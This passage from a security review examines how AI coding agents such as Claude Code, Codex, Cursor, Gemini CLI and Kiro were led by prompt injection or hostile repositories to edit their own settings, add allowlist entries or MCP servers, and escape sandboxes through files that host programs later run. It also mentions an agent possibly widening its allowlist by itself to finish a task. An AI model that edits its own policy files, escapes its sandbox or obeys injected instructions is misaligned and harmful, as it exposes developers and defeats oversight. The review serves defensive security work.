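Claude Code's status is less clear. paddo tested the startup check in version 2.1.259, in headless mode and in an untrusted folder, and the helper did not run. grith searched the program files of versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 and found text that switches off the helper setting when Claude Code calls Git. grith concludes that Anthropic added this protection after version 2.1.252. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the cloud review flaw is fixed, because that flaw used a different Git setting, which Manifold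 has not named. Finding the text in a program file also doesn't prove that every call to Git uses it.

The vendors disagreed about how serious the problem was. OpenAI published three CVEs and acknowledged that the helper ran outside Codex's sandbox. xAI closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of one it had already classed as merely informative. Hermes's developers never assessed the report, although Manifold contacted them six times. OpenAI's assessment is the reasonable one, because the flaw lets a stranger's program run with the user's permissions. The attack requires a zip file, which makes it less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it can do.

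### Wait for trust, or switch off the dangerous settings

VS Code dealt with this problem in 2021. According to paddo, from version 1.63.1 it ran no Git operations until the user trusted the folder. Claude Code later had the same problem. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how it ran Git before the trust prompt until version 2.0.34. paddo reports a further fix in 2.0.71, but in June 2026 Manifold found that the same Git setting worked again.

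paddo blames Anthropic's approach for this. Claude Code removes dangerous settings at each place where it calls Git, so every new feature that uses Git needs the same protection. The cloud review command arrived after Sonar's findings and did not have it.

Waiting until the user trusts the repository before running Git is simpler and has little downside, because the model doesn't need Git's information before the first turn. However, it doesn't protect a user who answers "yes" to the trust prompt. Switching off the Git settings that can start a program protects that user too, but only if the developers find all of them.

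Finding every way a repository can run commands is difficult, as GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) shows. DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop Git program for people who work with coding agents, blocked four ways for a repository to run commands through Git. A comment in its code mentioned another that it did not block, in which Git runs a filter program on a file's contents before comparing versions. A separate project file chooses the filter for each file, so the developers could not block this method by adding a fixed name to their list. An attacker's command could run when a developer viewed the changes to a file, well after startup. Versions 2.21.0 of Studio and 1.39.3 of the npm package fix the flaw, CVE-2026-102437. GitLab says several widely used coding agents have flaws of the same kind, but has not yet disclosed the details.

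A Git safety option introduced in 2022 doesn't stop GitSpawn. grith built a harmless version of the attack and found that it still worked in Git 2.43.0 with the option turned on. The option covers repositories hidden inside another project, but GitSpawn uses an ordinary repository with a malicious setting. The attack failed only when grith overrode that setting. grith sells a product that monitors agents, but anyone can easily repeat this test.

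Agents probably need both measures. Waiting protects users who refuse to trust a folder, and overriding the known settings protects at least some of those who accept.

### Programs planted in the project folder

If an agent looks for a tool in the project folder before looking elsewhere, a repository can sometimes run a program without a configuration setting. The attacker only has to include a program with the same name as the tool.

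The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that made Cursor on Windows run a program planted in a repository as soon as someone opened the folder, and repeatedly while the project stayed open. Unlike GitSpawn, this attack works on an ordinary clone. The security firm Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025 and last confirmed it in version 3.2.16, on 30 April 2026. There was no patch, CVE or advisory by 15 July, when the current release was 3.11. Cursor's response was Workspace Trust, which is off by default.

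Gemini CLI had a similar weakness on Windows. While looking for its container software, it could run a program that an attacker had planted in the project. That search presumably comes before the first model turn, since the sandbox has to exist before the agent can run commands in it. If so, attackers could use the sandbox setup to run code outside the container.

People who still use Gemini CLI cannot count on further fixes. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Google deprecated the program instead of patching a separate flaw in its plugins.

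### Sessions with no effective trust prompt

The trust prompt can also fail to appear because the program wrongly treats a folder as already trusted. Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-40068, which affected Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. Git allows several working folders to share one repository, and a small file in each folder records where the shared part is. Claude Code used that file to determine whether to trust the folder, but did not check the file's contents. An attacker could point the file to a folder the victim already trusted, and Claude Code would skip the prompt and run the project's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the path of such a folder, so the flaw is better suited to targeted attacks than to mass attacks. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.84.

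A feature meant to keep the work of Cursor's command-line agent in a separate folder ran a command from the repository before the trust prompt appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. The command ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched the sandbox on. Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026. Cursor fixed the timing three days later, though the gap in the sandbox reportedly remained. It then closed the report as having no security impact, which is hard to reconcile with such a quick fix.

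In headless mode, there may be no prompt. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes the risk this creates in continuous integration, where a server automatically builds and tests proposed changes. Anthropic publishes a tool for running Claude Code this way on GitHub. If a project runs it on pull requests from strangers, a stranger's settings file can start an MCP server that reads any secrets available to that run, such as the keys for publishing software. Adversa AI demonstrated this by sending the server's environment variables to an address it controlled.

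The danger depends on how the project has set up its server, and is much smaller when a run has no access to secrets. Claude Code's newer headless default refuses tool calls that need approval, but this might not help, because an MCP server can start before the model makes any call.

### What still runs after the user accepts

Many of these fixes made a project's commands run after the trust prompt instead of before it. Adversa AI's TrustFall research showed that in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a project's MCP servers still started as soon as the user accepted the prompt. The Claude Code demonstration again used a project setting that approved the server in advance. Anthropic declined the report, arguing that trusting a folder means consenting to its whole configuration. Its documentation now describes a separate approval prompt for a project's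 MCP servers, though some sessions skip it.

If one feature is protected, an attacker may use another. Codex now requires users to review a project's hooks before it runs them, so Datadog Security Labs looked for a way to start a program without a hook. In Codex, the project's MCP settings could start one. In Claude Code, a project setting caused the automatic Git checks to run a program from the repository.

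A vendor can also refuse to accept certain settings from a project, whether or not the user trusts it. Claude Code did this in version 2.1.257 for the mode that skips permission checks. This protects users who click "yes" too quickly when asked to trust a project. Teams can no longer share that setting through the project, but this is a minor drawback.

### How common risky settings are

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, searched public GitHub repositories for risky or faulty agent configuration. They started with 9,295 candidates and kept 3,171. Of these, 2,660 were setups that combined several kinds of configuration, and 511 were collections of skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts. The researchers reported six categories of problem:

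| Category | Setups (of 2,660) | Skill collections (of 511) |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that approves broad tool use in advance | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| Helper agent without a required description | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill without the standard header | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| Skill header without a description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |

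Only the first three rows concern security. Together they cover 409 setups, or 15.4%, because some setups have more than one of these problems.

The most common problem, found in 24.5% of the 1,063 setups that configure MCP servers, is a server whose settings name a software package but no version. When such a server starts, the machine may download whatever version of the package is current. An attacker who takes over the package can therefore reach everyone who uses the project without changing the repository, so the team will find nothing suspicious in the settings file.

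These figures measure exposure rather than attacks, because Kapner and colleagues examined only what the files declared. They did not check whether anyone had tampered with the packages, whether an agent would load the settings, or whether a sandbox would limit the damage. Their search also favoured projects that advertise agent tools and left out those with only an instruction file, so 24.5% is not an estimate for all software projects.

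The six categories also leave out hooks that run at startup and settings that let a project approve its own MCP servers, both of which Check Point exploited. For those attacks, it is more useful to know how many setups contain the relevant files. About 40% configure MCP servers and 20% have hooks or other settings files. In these projects, a pull request that edits such a file could easily look routine.

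Even a careful scan can misjudge what a setting does. The researchers' scanner at first flagged permissions for `find`, a file-search program that can also start other programs, and their separate checking script gave the same result. But according to Claude Code's documentation, a broad permission for `find` does not cover that use, so they removed 62 findings. The same line in a settings file may still be dangerous in another agent.

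Kapner and colleagues recommend pinning each MCP package to a specific version, which takes little effort and is worth doing. It works only if the software that fetches the package installs the chosen version. According to Help Net Security, the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that they had received the chosen version of a plugin. An attacker could replace a reviewed version with malicious code, and automatic updates could deliver it to people who had already installed the plugin. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0, but Copilot had no fix by 18 September 2026. MCP packages usually arrive by a different route, so this flaw is not a reason to leave them unpinned.

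## Agents that can write their own settings

In the attacks on project configuration, a stranger supplied the dangerous settings file. A coding agent can also write one itself, because it edits files and its settings are stored in files. These settings may control which commands need approval, which MCP servers start and whether the sandbox is on. If the agent can change them, a single injected instruction can get it to remove the limits meant to contain the damage.

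### Copilot, Cursor and Amp in 2025

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code could create and edit workspace files without asking the user, and it saved each edit to disk immediately. Those files included the project's VS Code settings, where one entry turned on auto-approval for all the agent's tools. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack that starts with an instruction in a source file, web page or GitHub issue. Copilot follows the instruction and adds the entry, which takes effect at once. It can then run terminal commands without asking the user.

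The mode was experimental, but the ordinary version of VS Code included it, so victims did not have to opt in. Invisible instructions also worked, though less reliably, and models often refuse them.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in August. At least two other researchers had also found it, which suggests it was not hard to spot. Microsoft rated its severity 7.8 out of 10, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate product, but gives no version numbers. VS Code users should check that their version is newer than the August 2025 fix.

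Cursor had a more cautious rule, which required the agent to get approval before editing an existing dotfile (many settings files and folders have names that start with a dot) but not before creating a new one. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), if a project had no file listing its MCP servers, an injected instruction could make the agent create one that named the attacker's program as a server, and Cursor would run the program without the user's approval. SecurityWeek reports that Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, also objected that suggested edits to the file took effect immediately. The flaw, CVE-2025-54135, has a severity score of 8.6 and affects every version before 1.3.9, which fixed it.

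Amp, an agent made by Sourcegraph, kept its settings outside the project, in the user's VS Code settings file. This is normally safer, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* showed that Amp could write outside it without asking. An injected instruction could make Amp add commands to its own allowlist or add an MCP server, which Amp started immediately. In the demonstration, the instruction was a comment in a short C program, and the user only had to ask Amp to explain the file. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days of the report. *Amp Code* lists no affected versions and advises users to run the latest one.

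All three products normally required the user's approval before running at least some commands. The attacks avoided this step by starting with a file edit, which the agent could make without approval because editing files is most of a coding agent's work. But an edit that adds an MCP server has the same effect as running a command, so it needs at least as much protection.

### Keeping the policy out of reach

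These cases violate the basic security principle that a system must not be able to change the policy that governs it. An employee's spending limit does little good if the employee can raise it. Embrace The Red applies this principle to coding agents in its advice on Amp, saying that neither an AI system nor an attacker controlling it should be able to change critical files without the developer's explicit consent.

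Operating-system sandboxes generally follow this principle while a command is running. On macOS, for example, a process cannot loosen the Seatbelt profile it started under. But developers often restart coding agents, and the settings file helps determine which limits apply after each restart. A command that can edit this file may therefore be able to loosen the next session's limits, even if it can't loosen its own.

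An agent that can write its own settings is a risk even when there is no attacker. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* points out that a model could change them by itself, for instance because of a hallucination. An agent that keeps running into an approval prompt for a command might also add that command to its allowlist to finish the task.

Forbidding these edits would be inconvenient, because users sometimes want an agent to set up an MCP server or tidy its own configuration. Asking the user first is a reasonable compromise, as long as the change has no effect until the user agrees. The approval requirement also has to cover new files, whereas Cursor's covered only existing ones.

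### Configuration-based sandbox escape

In April 2026, researchers at Cymulate, a company that sells simulated attacks for testing security, described how the same weakness could defeat a sandbox. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, named it "configuration-based sandbox escape". It works in three steps:

1. A hostile command in the sandbox, or an agent following an injected instruction, writes a settings file that the sandbox should have protected.
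2. The session ends, but the file stays on the disk because the sandbox and the host share that folder.
3. The user starts the agent again. The agent's main program loads the file on the host and follows it, for example by running a hook with the user's full permissions.

The sandbox allows the write, and the agent loads its settings at startup as usual, so the attacker does not need a flaw in the operating system or the container software. Because the settings file remains after the attack, the attacker's command can run each time the user starts the agent.

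Kalendarov and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already run code in the sandbox or influence the agent's tool calls. That is a fair test, since a sandbox is meant for cases where the model or a command has gone wrong, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get that far. In the Codex demonstrations, the researchers typed the instructions directly instead of hiding them in a web page or README.

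They found the weakness in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, although each product had left a different opening.

### Claude Code's missing settings file

On Linux, Claude Code builds its sandbox with bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the disk. Claude Code made the project folder writable and then made some settings files inside it read-only, including `.claude/settings.json`, the shared project settings file that can contain hooks.

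Claude Code protected a project's `settings.json` file only if it existed when the sandbox started. The file did not exist by default, because Claude Code creates it only when someone sets up project-level settings. Its folder was writable, so a command in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) confirms that the hook would run with the host's privileges when the user restarted Claude Code.

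Turning the sandbox back on for the next session would not have helped, because hooks run outside it. The trust prompt probably would not have helped either, because the user had already trusted the folder in order to start the first session.

Claude Code protected a settings file only if it existed when the sandbox started, so projects without one, the most common case, were exposed to this attack. Kalendarov and colleagues recommended that users create an empty settings file before starting the sandbox so that Claude Code would protect it.

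The mistake probably happened because skipping missing files avoids an error at startup and causes no visible problem afterwards. Bubblewrap makes a file read-only by attaching it to the sandbox's view of the disk in read-only form, and it can't attach a file that doesn't exist.

The flaw, CVE-2026-25725, affects every version of Claude Code before 2.1.2 and has a severity score of 7.7. It matters only to people who have turned on the sandbox, which is off by default. Without the sandbox, a hostile command already runs on the host and does not need to escape.

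### Gemini CLI's shared settings folder

Gemini CLI can run in a container, where it needs access to the project and the user's configuration. Kalendarov and colleagues found that, on both Linux and Windows, it provided this by giving the container write access to the user's whole `.gemini` folder.

Gemini CLI loads settings from the folder at every start, whichever project the user opens, so one hostile project could change the settings for all the others. In Claude Code, a file planted in the project folder took effect only when the user went back to that project. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI on Linux, where the attacker's command ran on the host before the next sandbox had started.

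The same folder holds the token that Gemini CLI uses to log in to the user's Google account. Code in the container could read the token and send it to an attacker without waiting for a restart, and the token stayed valid until someone revoked it. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, the token also gives access to Google Cloud. What an attacker could do there depends on the victim's permissions, so the researchers advise against using Gemini CLI with an account that can administer cloud projects.

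Making the folder read-only would have stopped the change to the settings but not the theft of the token. The agent needs some way to log in from inside the container, so to protect the token, Google would have to give the agent a more limited credential or keep the login outside the container. Protecting the settings is easier, because there is little reason for a command in the sandbox to change them.

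The same study also covers Gemini CLI's planted-program flaw on Windows.

### Codex's missing settings folder

Codex had nearly the same gap as Claude Code, but it affected a whole folder. Codex keeps project settings in `.codex` and makes that folder read-only if it exists. If the folder didn't exist, as in most new projects, Codex's file-editing tool could create it and write a settings file there without asking the user.

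Kalendarov and colleagues found two ways to exploit this. Codex has a setting that names a command to run after each turn, which people use for desktop notifications, for example. That command ran outside the sandbox. An attacker could use the setting to run a program on the host after the next restart while leaving the sandbox on, so a user wouldn't detect the attack by checking whether the sandbox was enabled.

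The other method used the settings file to turn off the sandbox, the approval prompts and the warning that appears when Codex has full access. The attacker also added instructions to the project's standing instruction file. After a restart, the model read those instructions and could carry them out without restrictions. This method depends on the model following planted instructions a second time, so it is probably less reliable than the notification command, which runs regardless of what the model does.

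### OpenAI's reason and Cymulate's rebuttal

The three vendors handled the reports very differently. The table shows their responses as of 7 April 2026, when Cymulate published, and what users should know now.

| Product | Reported | Response by 7 April 2026 | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5 January 2026 | Fixed on 21 January, with a bounty and a CVE | Fixed in 2.1.2 |
| Gemini CLI | 7 January 2026 | Receipt acknowledged, but no fix or decision after 90 days | Product deprecated; users should not assume they are protected |
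| Codex CLI | 16 February 2026 | Closed as informational on 24 February | Gap closed on Linux and macOS in 0.118.0 |

OpenAI closed the Codex report on the grounds that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the project's settings file required the user's approval in Codex's `--full-auto` mode.

Kalendarov and colleagues replied the same day that the flaw was Codex's ability to create its own settings folder without approval, and that prompt injection was only the means of delivery. They said their video showed Codex doing this. OpenAI did not answer. Bugcrowd, acting for OpenAI, confirmed on 19 March that the decision stood.

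The researchers had the better argument. OpenAI's first reason would excuse almost any sandbox failure in a coding agent, because prompt injection is one of the main threats the sandbox is meant to contain. The second reason was true of a folder that already existed, so it did not apply to the missing folder in the report.

One week after Bugcrowd's final answer, OpenAI's developers described the problem in much the same way. Their code change of 26 March, *Protect first-time project .codex creation across Linux and macOS sandboxes* (2026), acknowledges that Codex could create files in a missing `.codex` folder without the approval required for later changes. It does not mention Cymulate, so OpenAI may have found the gap independently.

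On macOS, the new rules block writes to the folder's path and to anything inside it, so a command cannot create the folder. On Linux, Codex puts an empty placeholder where the missing folder would go. This solves the problem Claude Code had with missing files, and it barely inconveniences users, since the agent can still ask for approval to create the folder.

OpenAI included the change in Codex 0.118.0 and said in the release notes that it closed a gap in which "the initial write could bypass normal approval checks". Cymulate still called the flaw "not fixed" in its article on 7 April, although the change was already in OpenAI's code. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by telling the researchers. Cymulate lists no CVE for the Codex flaw, so companies that use CVE records to find outdated software may not learn that they should replace versions before 0.118.0.

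OpenAI has also closed the route through the notification command. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex now ignores that setting in a project's file and accepts it only from the user's personal settings. This protects users even if a hostile file gets into the project some other way, such as in a pull request. Codex does not ignore a project's sandbox mode or approval policy, so it is mainly the folder's protection that blocks the other method. Codex loads project settings only if the user trusts the project, but someone who has been working in a folder has usually trusted it already.

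The March change covers Linux and macOS, so people who run Codex directly on Windows may not have the same protection. Codex uses its Linux sandbox inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which runs Linux programs on Windows. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still describes `.codex` as read-only "when it exists as a directory", the condition that left the original gap. That description is probably out of date, because a later OpenAI code change again states that a missing `.codex` folder stays protected on Linux.

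### A sandbox boundary chosen by the model

An earlier flaw in Codex let the model move the sandbox's boundary without writing a settings file. When the model asks Codex to run a command, it can also name the folder to run it in. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat that folder as the sandbox's writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session.

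For example, a user might start Codex in a project folder and expect it to write only there. If the model named the user's home folder when it ran a command, the sandbox could let the command change files anywhere in that folder. An injected instruction could cause this, or the model could simply be wrong about where a file was. The attack also worked immediately, whereas the attacks in Cymulate's study that planted a settings file had to wait for a restart. The limits on network access stayed in place, so a command could damage or plant files but could not send them anywhere directly.

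Miggo, a security company, traces the mistake to a single variable in Codex. The variable set both where a command should run, which the model may reasonably choose, and the area that the sandbox would let the command change. The fix in version 0.39.0 still lets the model choose where a command runs, but bases the writable area on where the user started the session. Codex also now resolves the path of that area to its true location on the disk before applying the limits.

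This fix has almost no downside for users, because the model can do its work without controlling the boundary. Wiz's *CVE-2025-59532* reports that the flaw also affected the Codex extension for VS Code up to version 0.4.11. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 and dates the advisory to 22 September 2025.

### Kiro and the warning that did not wait

The fault recurred despite publicity about the 2025 cases. Embrace The Red tested Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, on the day of its release in 2025 and found that an injected instruction could make it change both its command allowlist and its MCP settings. A year later, *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) described another attack through Kiro's MCP settings, drawing on Fishbein's joint research with Eran Segal of Kodem Security.

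The earlier attack changed settings files in the project, while the later one changed a file in the user's home folder. Kiro protected some other paths but let the agent write to this one without approval. Whenever the file changed, Kiro reloaded it and started the servers it listed. Kiro sometimes asked the user to approve the changed MCP settings, but it reloaded them whatever the user answered. A prompt like this may be worse than none, because a user who clicks "no" will reasonably think they have stopped the change.

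In the demonstration, the attacker's web page looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions in tiny white text. The user approved Kiro's request to open the page. Kiro then wrote the settings file and started the attacker's program, which sent basic details about the computer to a test server. Fishbein reports that with Kiro's default settings, the attack succeeded within one or two attempts.

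The test made the attack somewhat easier, because the user had asked Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions". This is a common request for a setup guide, but it gives the model more reason to act on the page's contents than a request for a summary would. Fishbein suggests that a routine request for a summary could also trigger the attack, but the published demonstration does not test this. Either way, the user had agreed to open a web page, not to add a new MCP server.

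Fishbein concludes that the protection has to be in the platform and hold even when an attacker has completely misled the model. The evidence supports this, since the model's judgement was the only safeguard against the hidden text changing the settings file. Requiring approval before the write or the reload would have given the user a chance to stop the attack.

The researchers tested Kiro 0.9.2 on macOS and 0.10.16 on Linux. They reported the flaw on 11 February 2026, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, told them on 3 April that the latest release contained a fix. AWS did not specify the version, but the researchers confirmed that the attack no longer worked in 0.11.130. Amazon decided not to issue a CVE.

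## Files the agent writes and other programs run

A vendor can list its agent's own settings files and block the agent from changing them. But a project folder also contains files that other programs run, such as editor tasks, Git settings and the project's copy of Python. If the agent can write one of these, it can stay within its sandbox and still cause code to run on the host. Four of the seven findings in Pillar Security's July 2026 series are clear examples of this.

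### How a permitted write becomes a command on the host

The attack has four steps:

1. An injected instruction leads the agent to create or change a file in the workspace, which the sandbox allows.
2. The file stays on the disk, where programs outside the sandbox can also read it.
3. One of those programs, such as an editor extension, Git or a task runner, finds the file during its normal work.
4. That program runs the file, or a command named in it, with the developer's permissions.

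No single component has enough information to detect the attack. The sandbox handles only a write to an allowed folder. The approval check may examine that write, but it never receives the harmful command, which a program on the host runs. That program has no record of who wrote the file. The developer sees the agent editing files, as they asked it to.

Cohen and colleagues argue that it is harder to monitor how other programs use an agent's files on a developer's machine than elsewhere. A company can log the step on a build server that uses the agent's output, but on a laptop, one local program writes a file and another uses it in the same user session, with nothing in between to record the connection.

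In at least three of the four demonstrations, the researchers typed the instructions to the agent themselves. The tests show that the host runs the planted file, but they did not measure how often an instruction hidden in a README would get an agent to write that file.

### Cursor and hooks made for Claude Code

Cursor can load hooks from a settings file written for Claude Code. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) had Cursor's agent create such a file, with a hook set to run when the agent finished its turn. When the turn ended, Cursor ran the hook's command on the host. The user did not have to restart anything or approve the command.

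Cursor's approval and sandbox rules covered commands that the agent proposed, but Cursor's hook system started this one. Cohen blames a common mistake with compatibility features: developers protect their own product's settings folder but assume that supporting another product's format is harmless. Claude Code's protections for its settings did not apply either, because Claude Code was not running.

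NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) notes that a malicious project could also include the file, so the attack did not always require the agent to write anything. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

Cohen recommends asking the user for approval before running a hook from the workspace, with a prompt that names the command and the file it came from. He considers it safer still to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. That would limit the damage even if the user approved a bad hook, though some legitimate hooks probably need access that the sandbox blocks.

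### A replaced Python interpreter

Python developers usually give each project a virtual environment, a folder with its own Python interpreter and packages. Cursor comes with Microsoft's Python extension. When someone opens a project, the extension searches it for these environments and runs each interpreter it finds outside the sandbox to learn the interpreter's version and location.

In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent replace an interpreter with a script that ran his commands and then started the real interpreter. The extension still got the expected answer, so nothing seemed broken.

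Cursor's macOS sandbox kept the agent away from the home folder and SSH keys, but it treated everything in the workspace as harmless data and had no rule protecting the interpreter. Projects without a virtual environment were exposed too, because the agent could create one. Creating one also triggered the extension's search, so the attacker did not have to wait for the developer to reopen the project.

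Lisichkin suggests either turning off the automatic search or preventing sandboxed commands from changing the files that make up an environment. Turning off the search seems less disruptive. Developers would have to choose an interpreter themselves, but agents could still create environments and install packages, which they often need to do.

When Pillar published, Cursor had a fix but the flaw had no CVE. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) has since listed it as affecting macOS versions of Cursor before 3.1.2 when the agent runs in Auto-Run Sandbox mode. Updating to 3.0.0 for the hook fix therefore did not fix this flaw.

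### A Git folder with another name

Git's settings can name programs for Git to run, so an agent that can write to those settings can set up a command that Git later runs on the host. Cursor fixed one such flaw in version 2.5. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), earlier versions did not properly protect the settings and hooks in a project's `.git` folder.

*Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) describes a way around a rule in Cursor's macOS sandbox that blocked writes to any file whose path ended in `.git/config`. Git can keep a repository's settings in a folder with a different name and leave a file called `.git` that records where the folder is. Cohen had the agent create a repository this way. The path of its settings file did not match the rule, so the sandbox let the agent write to it.

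The agent then named a helper program in the same performance setting that GitSpawn used. Without a helper, Git has to search the whole project every time, and GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022) explains that this can be slow in a project with millions of files. When Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and checked its status, Git started the helper outside the sandbox.

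Cohen's helper opened the Calculator app. An earlier attempt to open Calculator from inside the sandbox had failed, so its appearance was good evidence that a program outside the sandbox had opened it.

Cohen's method can work through an ordinary clone, unlike GitSpawn. A cloned README can contain an instruction to create the repository, and the agent then writes the settings on the victim's machine.

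Cohen wants the sandbox to find the real Git folder and protect it, whatever its name. He also wants the Git extension to switch off helper programs while it examines a new repository, and ideally to ask the user before trusting a repository it has just found. Switching off helper programs is the more reliable measure because it works even if the sandbox misses a folder. Without them, Git would be slower in very large projects but would still find changes.

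### A task file in Antigravity

Google built Antigravity on VS Code, so it also has tasks that can start when a user opens a folder. Lisichkin (2026) found in *A time bomb in .vscode* that Antigravity's agent could write such a task even in Secure Mode. The task did nothing until the user restarted Antigravity and reopened the project. The editor's task runner then ran it on the host, outside Secure Mode's limits. In the demonstration, the agent finished by asking the user to restart, a request that is unlikely to seem suspicious coming from an editor.

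Antigravity's file-writing tools refused to write outside the project. Inside it, they blocked writes to Git's folder and to several files in the editor's settings folder, but not to the task file. Lisichkin calls the task file the only name missing from the blocklist, but his own demonstration also wrote two other files in the same folder, so the list probably had more gaps.

Google accepted the finding as a valid sandbox bypass but lowered its rating because it considered the attack "difficult to exploit". Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* adds that Google cited social engineering or trust in a malicious repository for both Antigravity findings. Cohen and colleagues' table includes that explanation only for the finding about Antigravity's sandbox profile.

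The attacker needs the model to follow an injected instruction and the user to reopen the project. Developers reopen projects all the time, so the second condition is easy to meet. The first may be harder, and Pillar gives no success rate. But Secure Mode is supposed to limit the damage when someone has misled the model, so the gap is worth fixing even if misleading the model is difficult.

As with the sandbox profile, Google had not patched this flaw when The Next Web reported on it in July. Antigravity users should check any changes to the editor's settings folder before reopening a project that an agent has worked in.

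The table gives the status of all four flaws. The severity scores are out of 10.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Status | Identifier and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude hooks in Cursor | Before 3.0.0; Cohen lists 2.4.37 | Fixed in 3.0.0 | CVE-2026-48124, 8.5 |
| Python interpreter in Cursor | Before 3.1.2 on macOS | Fixed in 3.1.2 | CVE-2026-73217, 7.7 |
| Renamed Git folder in Cursor | No starting version given | Fixed in 3.0.0 | Awaiting a CVE in July 2026 |
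| Editor task in Antigravity | No version given | Not patched, according to July reports | None given |

### Why a list of dangerous filenames falls short

The obvious fix for each of these findings, adding another name to the list of protected files, often fails. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) explains that a security check approves a name, such as a path, but another program later determines which file or folder that name refers to and how to use it.

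Git and Python tools often recognise a folder by its contents. Git treats any folder as a repository if it contains a file called `HEAD` and two standard subfolders. Cursor's Python extension searched up to two levels below the top of the project for Python environments, which it recognised by the files inside them. Lisichkin tested this with folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`, and the extension ran the planted program in both, so a rule against the usual folder names would not have prevented it.

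Letter case causes another mismatch. By default, macOS treats `.env` and `.ENV` as the same file, but a rule that compares exact spelling does not. The check can look up the spelling stored on the disk, but a file the agent is about to create has no stored spelling yet, so Commey ignores case when comparing names. A hard link (another directory entry for the same file) can also give a file a second name, so a rule about one name may not protect the file when a program opens it by the other.

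Commey's own prototype has rules that require approval before the agent writes the files that make a folder work as a repository or a virtual environment, wherever those files are. These rules would have covered the renamed folders in Pillar's tests, but the vendor still has to know how each program recognises its files. By default, the prototype allows writes to any path that matches no rule, so a program that nobody has considered could still run something the agent wrote.

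Rules about names can also block harmless work. In the forum thread *Sandbox blocks `uv run` due to .gitignore marker file in uv cache*, a user of Cursor 2.2.43 reports that the sandbox stopped a Python tool from creating an ordinary `.gitignore` file, which lists files for Git to leave out. The only workaround the user found was to give the command full permissions. An Antigravity user reports a similar problem in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*. The sandbox blocked everything listed in the project's main `.gitignore` file, including the project's own Python interpreter, so the user suggested disabling the file's entries between commits. These are individual complaints, but both workarounds weaken a protection.

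Lisichkin prefers a list of permitted files to a list of forbidden ones, but he does not think either would solve the problem. He wants editors to stop automatically running configuration that an agent wrote. The editor is the better place for the main protection, because its developers know which files it runs. However, the editor would have to track who wrote each file or ask before running any new or changed configuration.

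Even then, some of what an agent writes would run on the host, because developers eventually run the code they use agents to write. But a developer who runs a test suite has chosen to do so and can read the changes first. In Pillar's attacks, the editor ran the file without giving the developer that chance.

### The Cuckoo Attack

While Pillar's researchers were trying to escape from sandboxes, *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker could hide a lasting command in a settings change that the user had asked for.

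The researchers copied the repository of a popular MCP server and changed the installation instructions in its README. When a user asks an agent to install the server from the copy, the agent has to add an entry to the editor's MCP settings, including the command that starts the server. The altered README leads the agent to add the attacker's command to that entry. The real server still starts normally, so the user sees no error message, and the attacker's command runs each time the server starts.

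Antivirus software might delete the malicious program, but the command that downloads it would still be in the settings file and could download it again. If a team shares that file through its repository, the command can also reach other team members. Liu and colleagues argue that an attack could spread like a worm this way, but they did not demonstrate it.

When the README contained a download command with an unrelated web address, the agent often left the command out of the settings. It kept the command when the address appeared to belong to the server being installed.

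Liu and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and editor. The table shows whether the attacker's command ran and how many times the user had to approve something during the installation.

| Agent and editor | Model | Command ran | Approvals, auto-approve off | Approvals, auto-approve on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline in VS Code | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Claude 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
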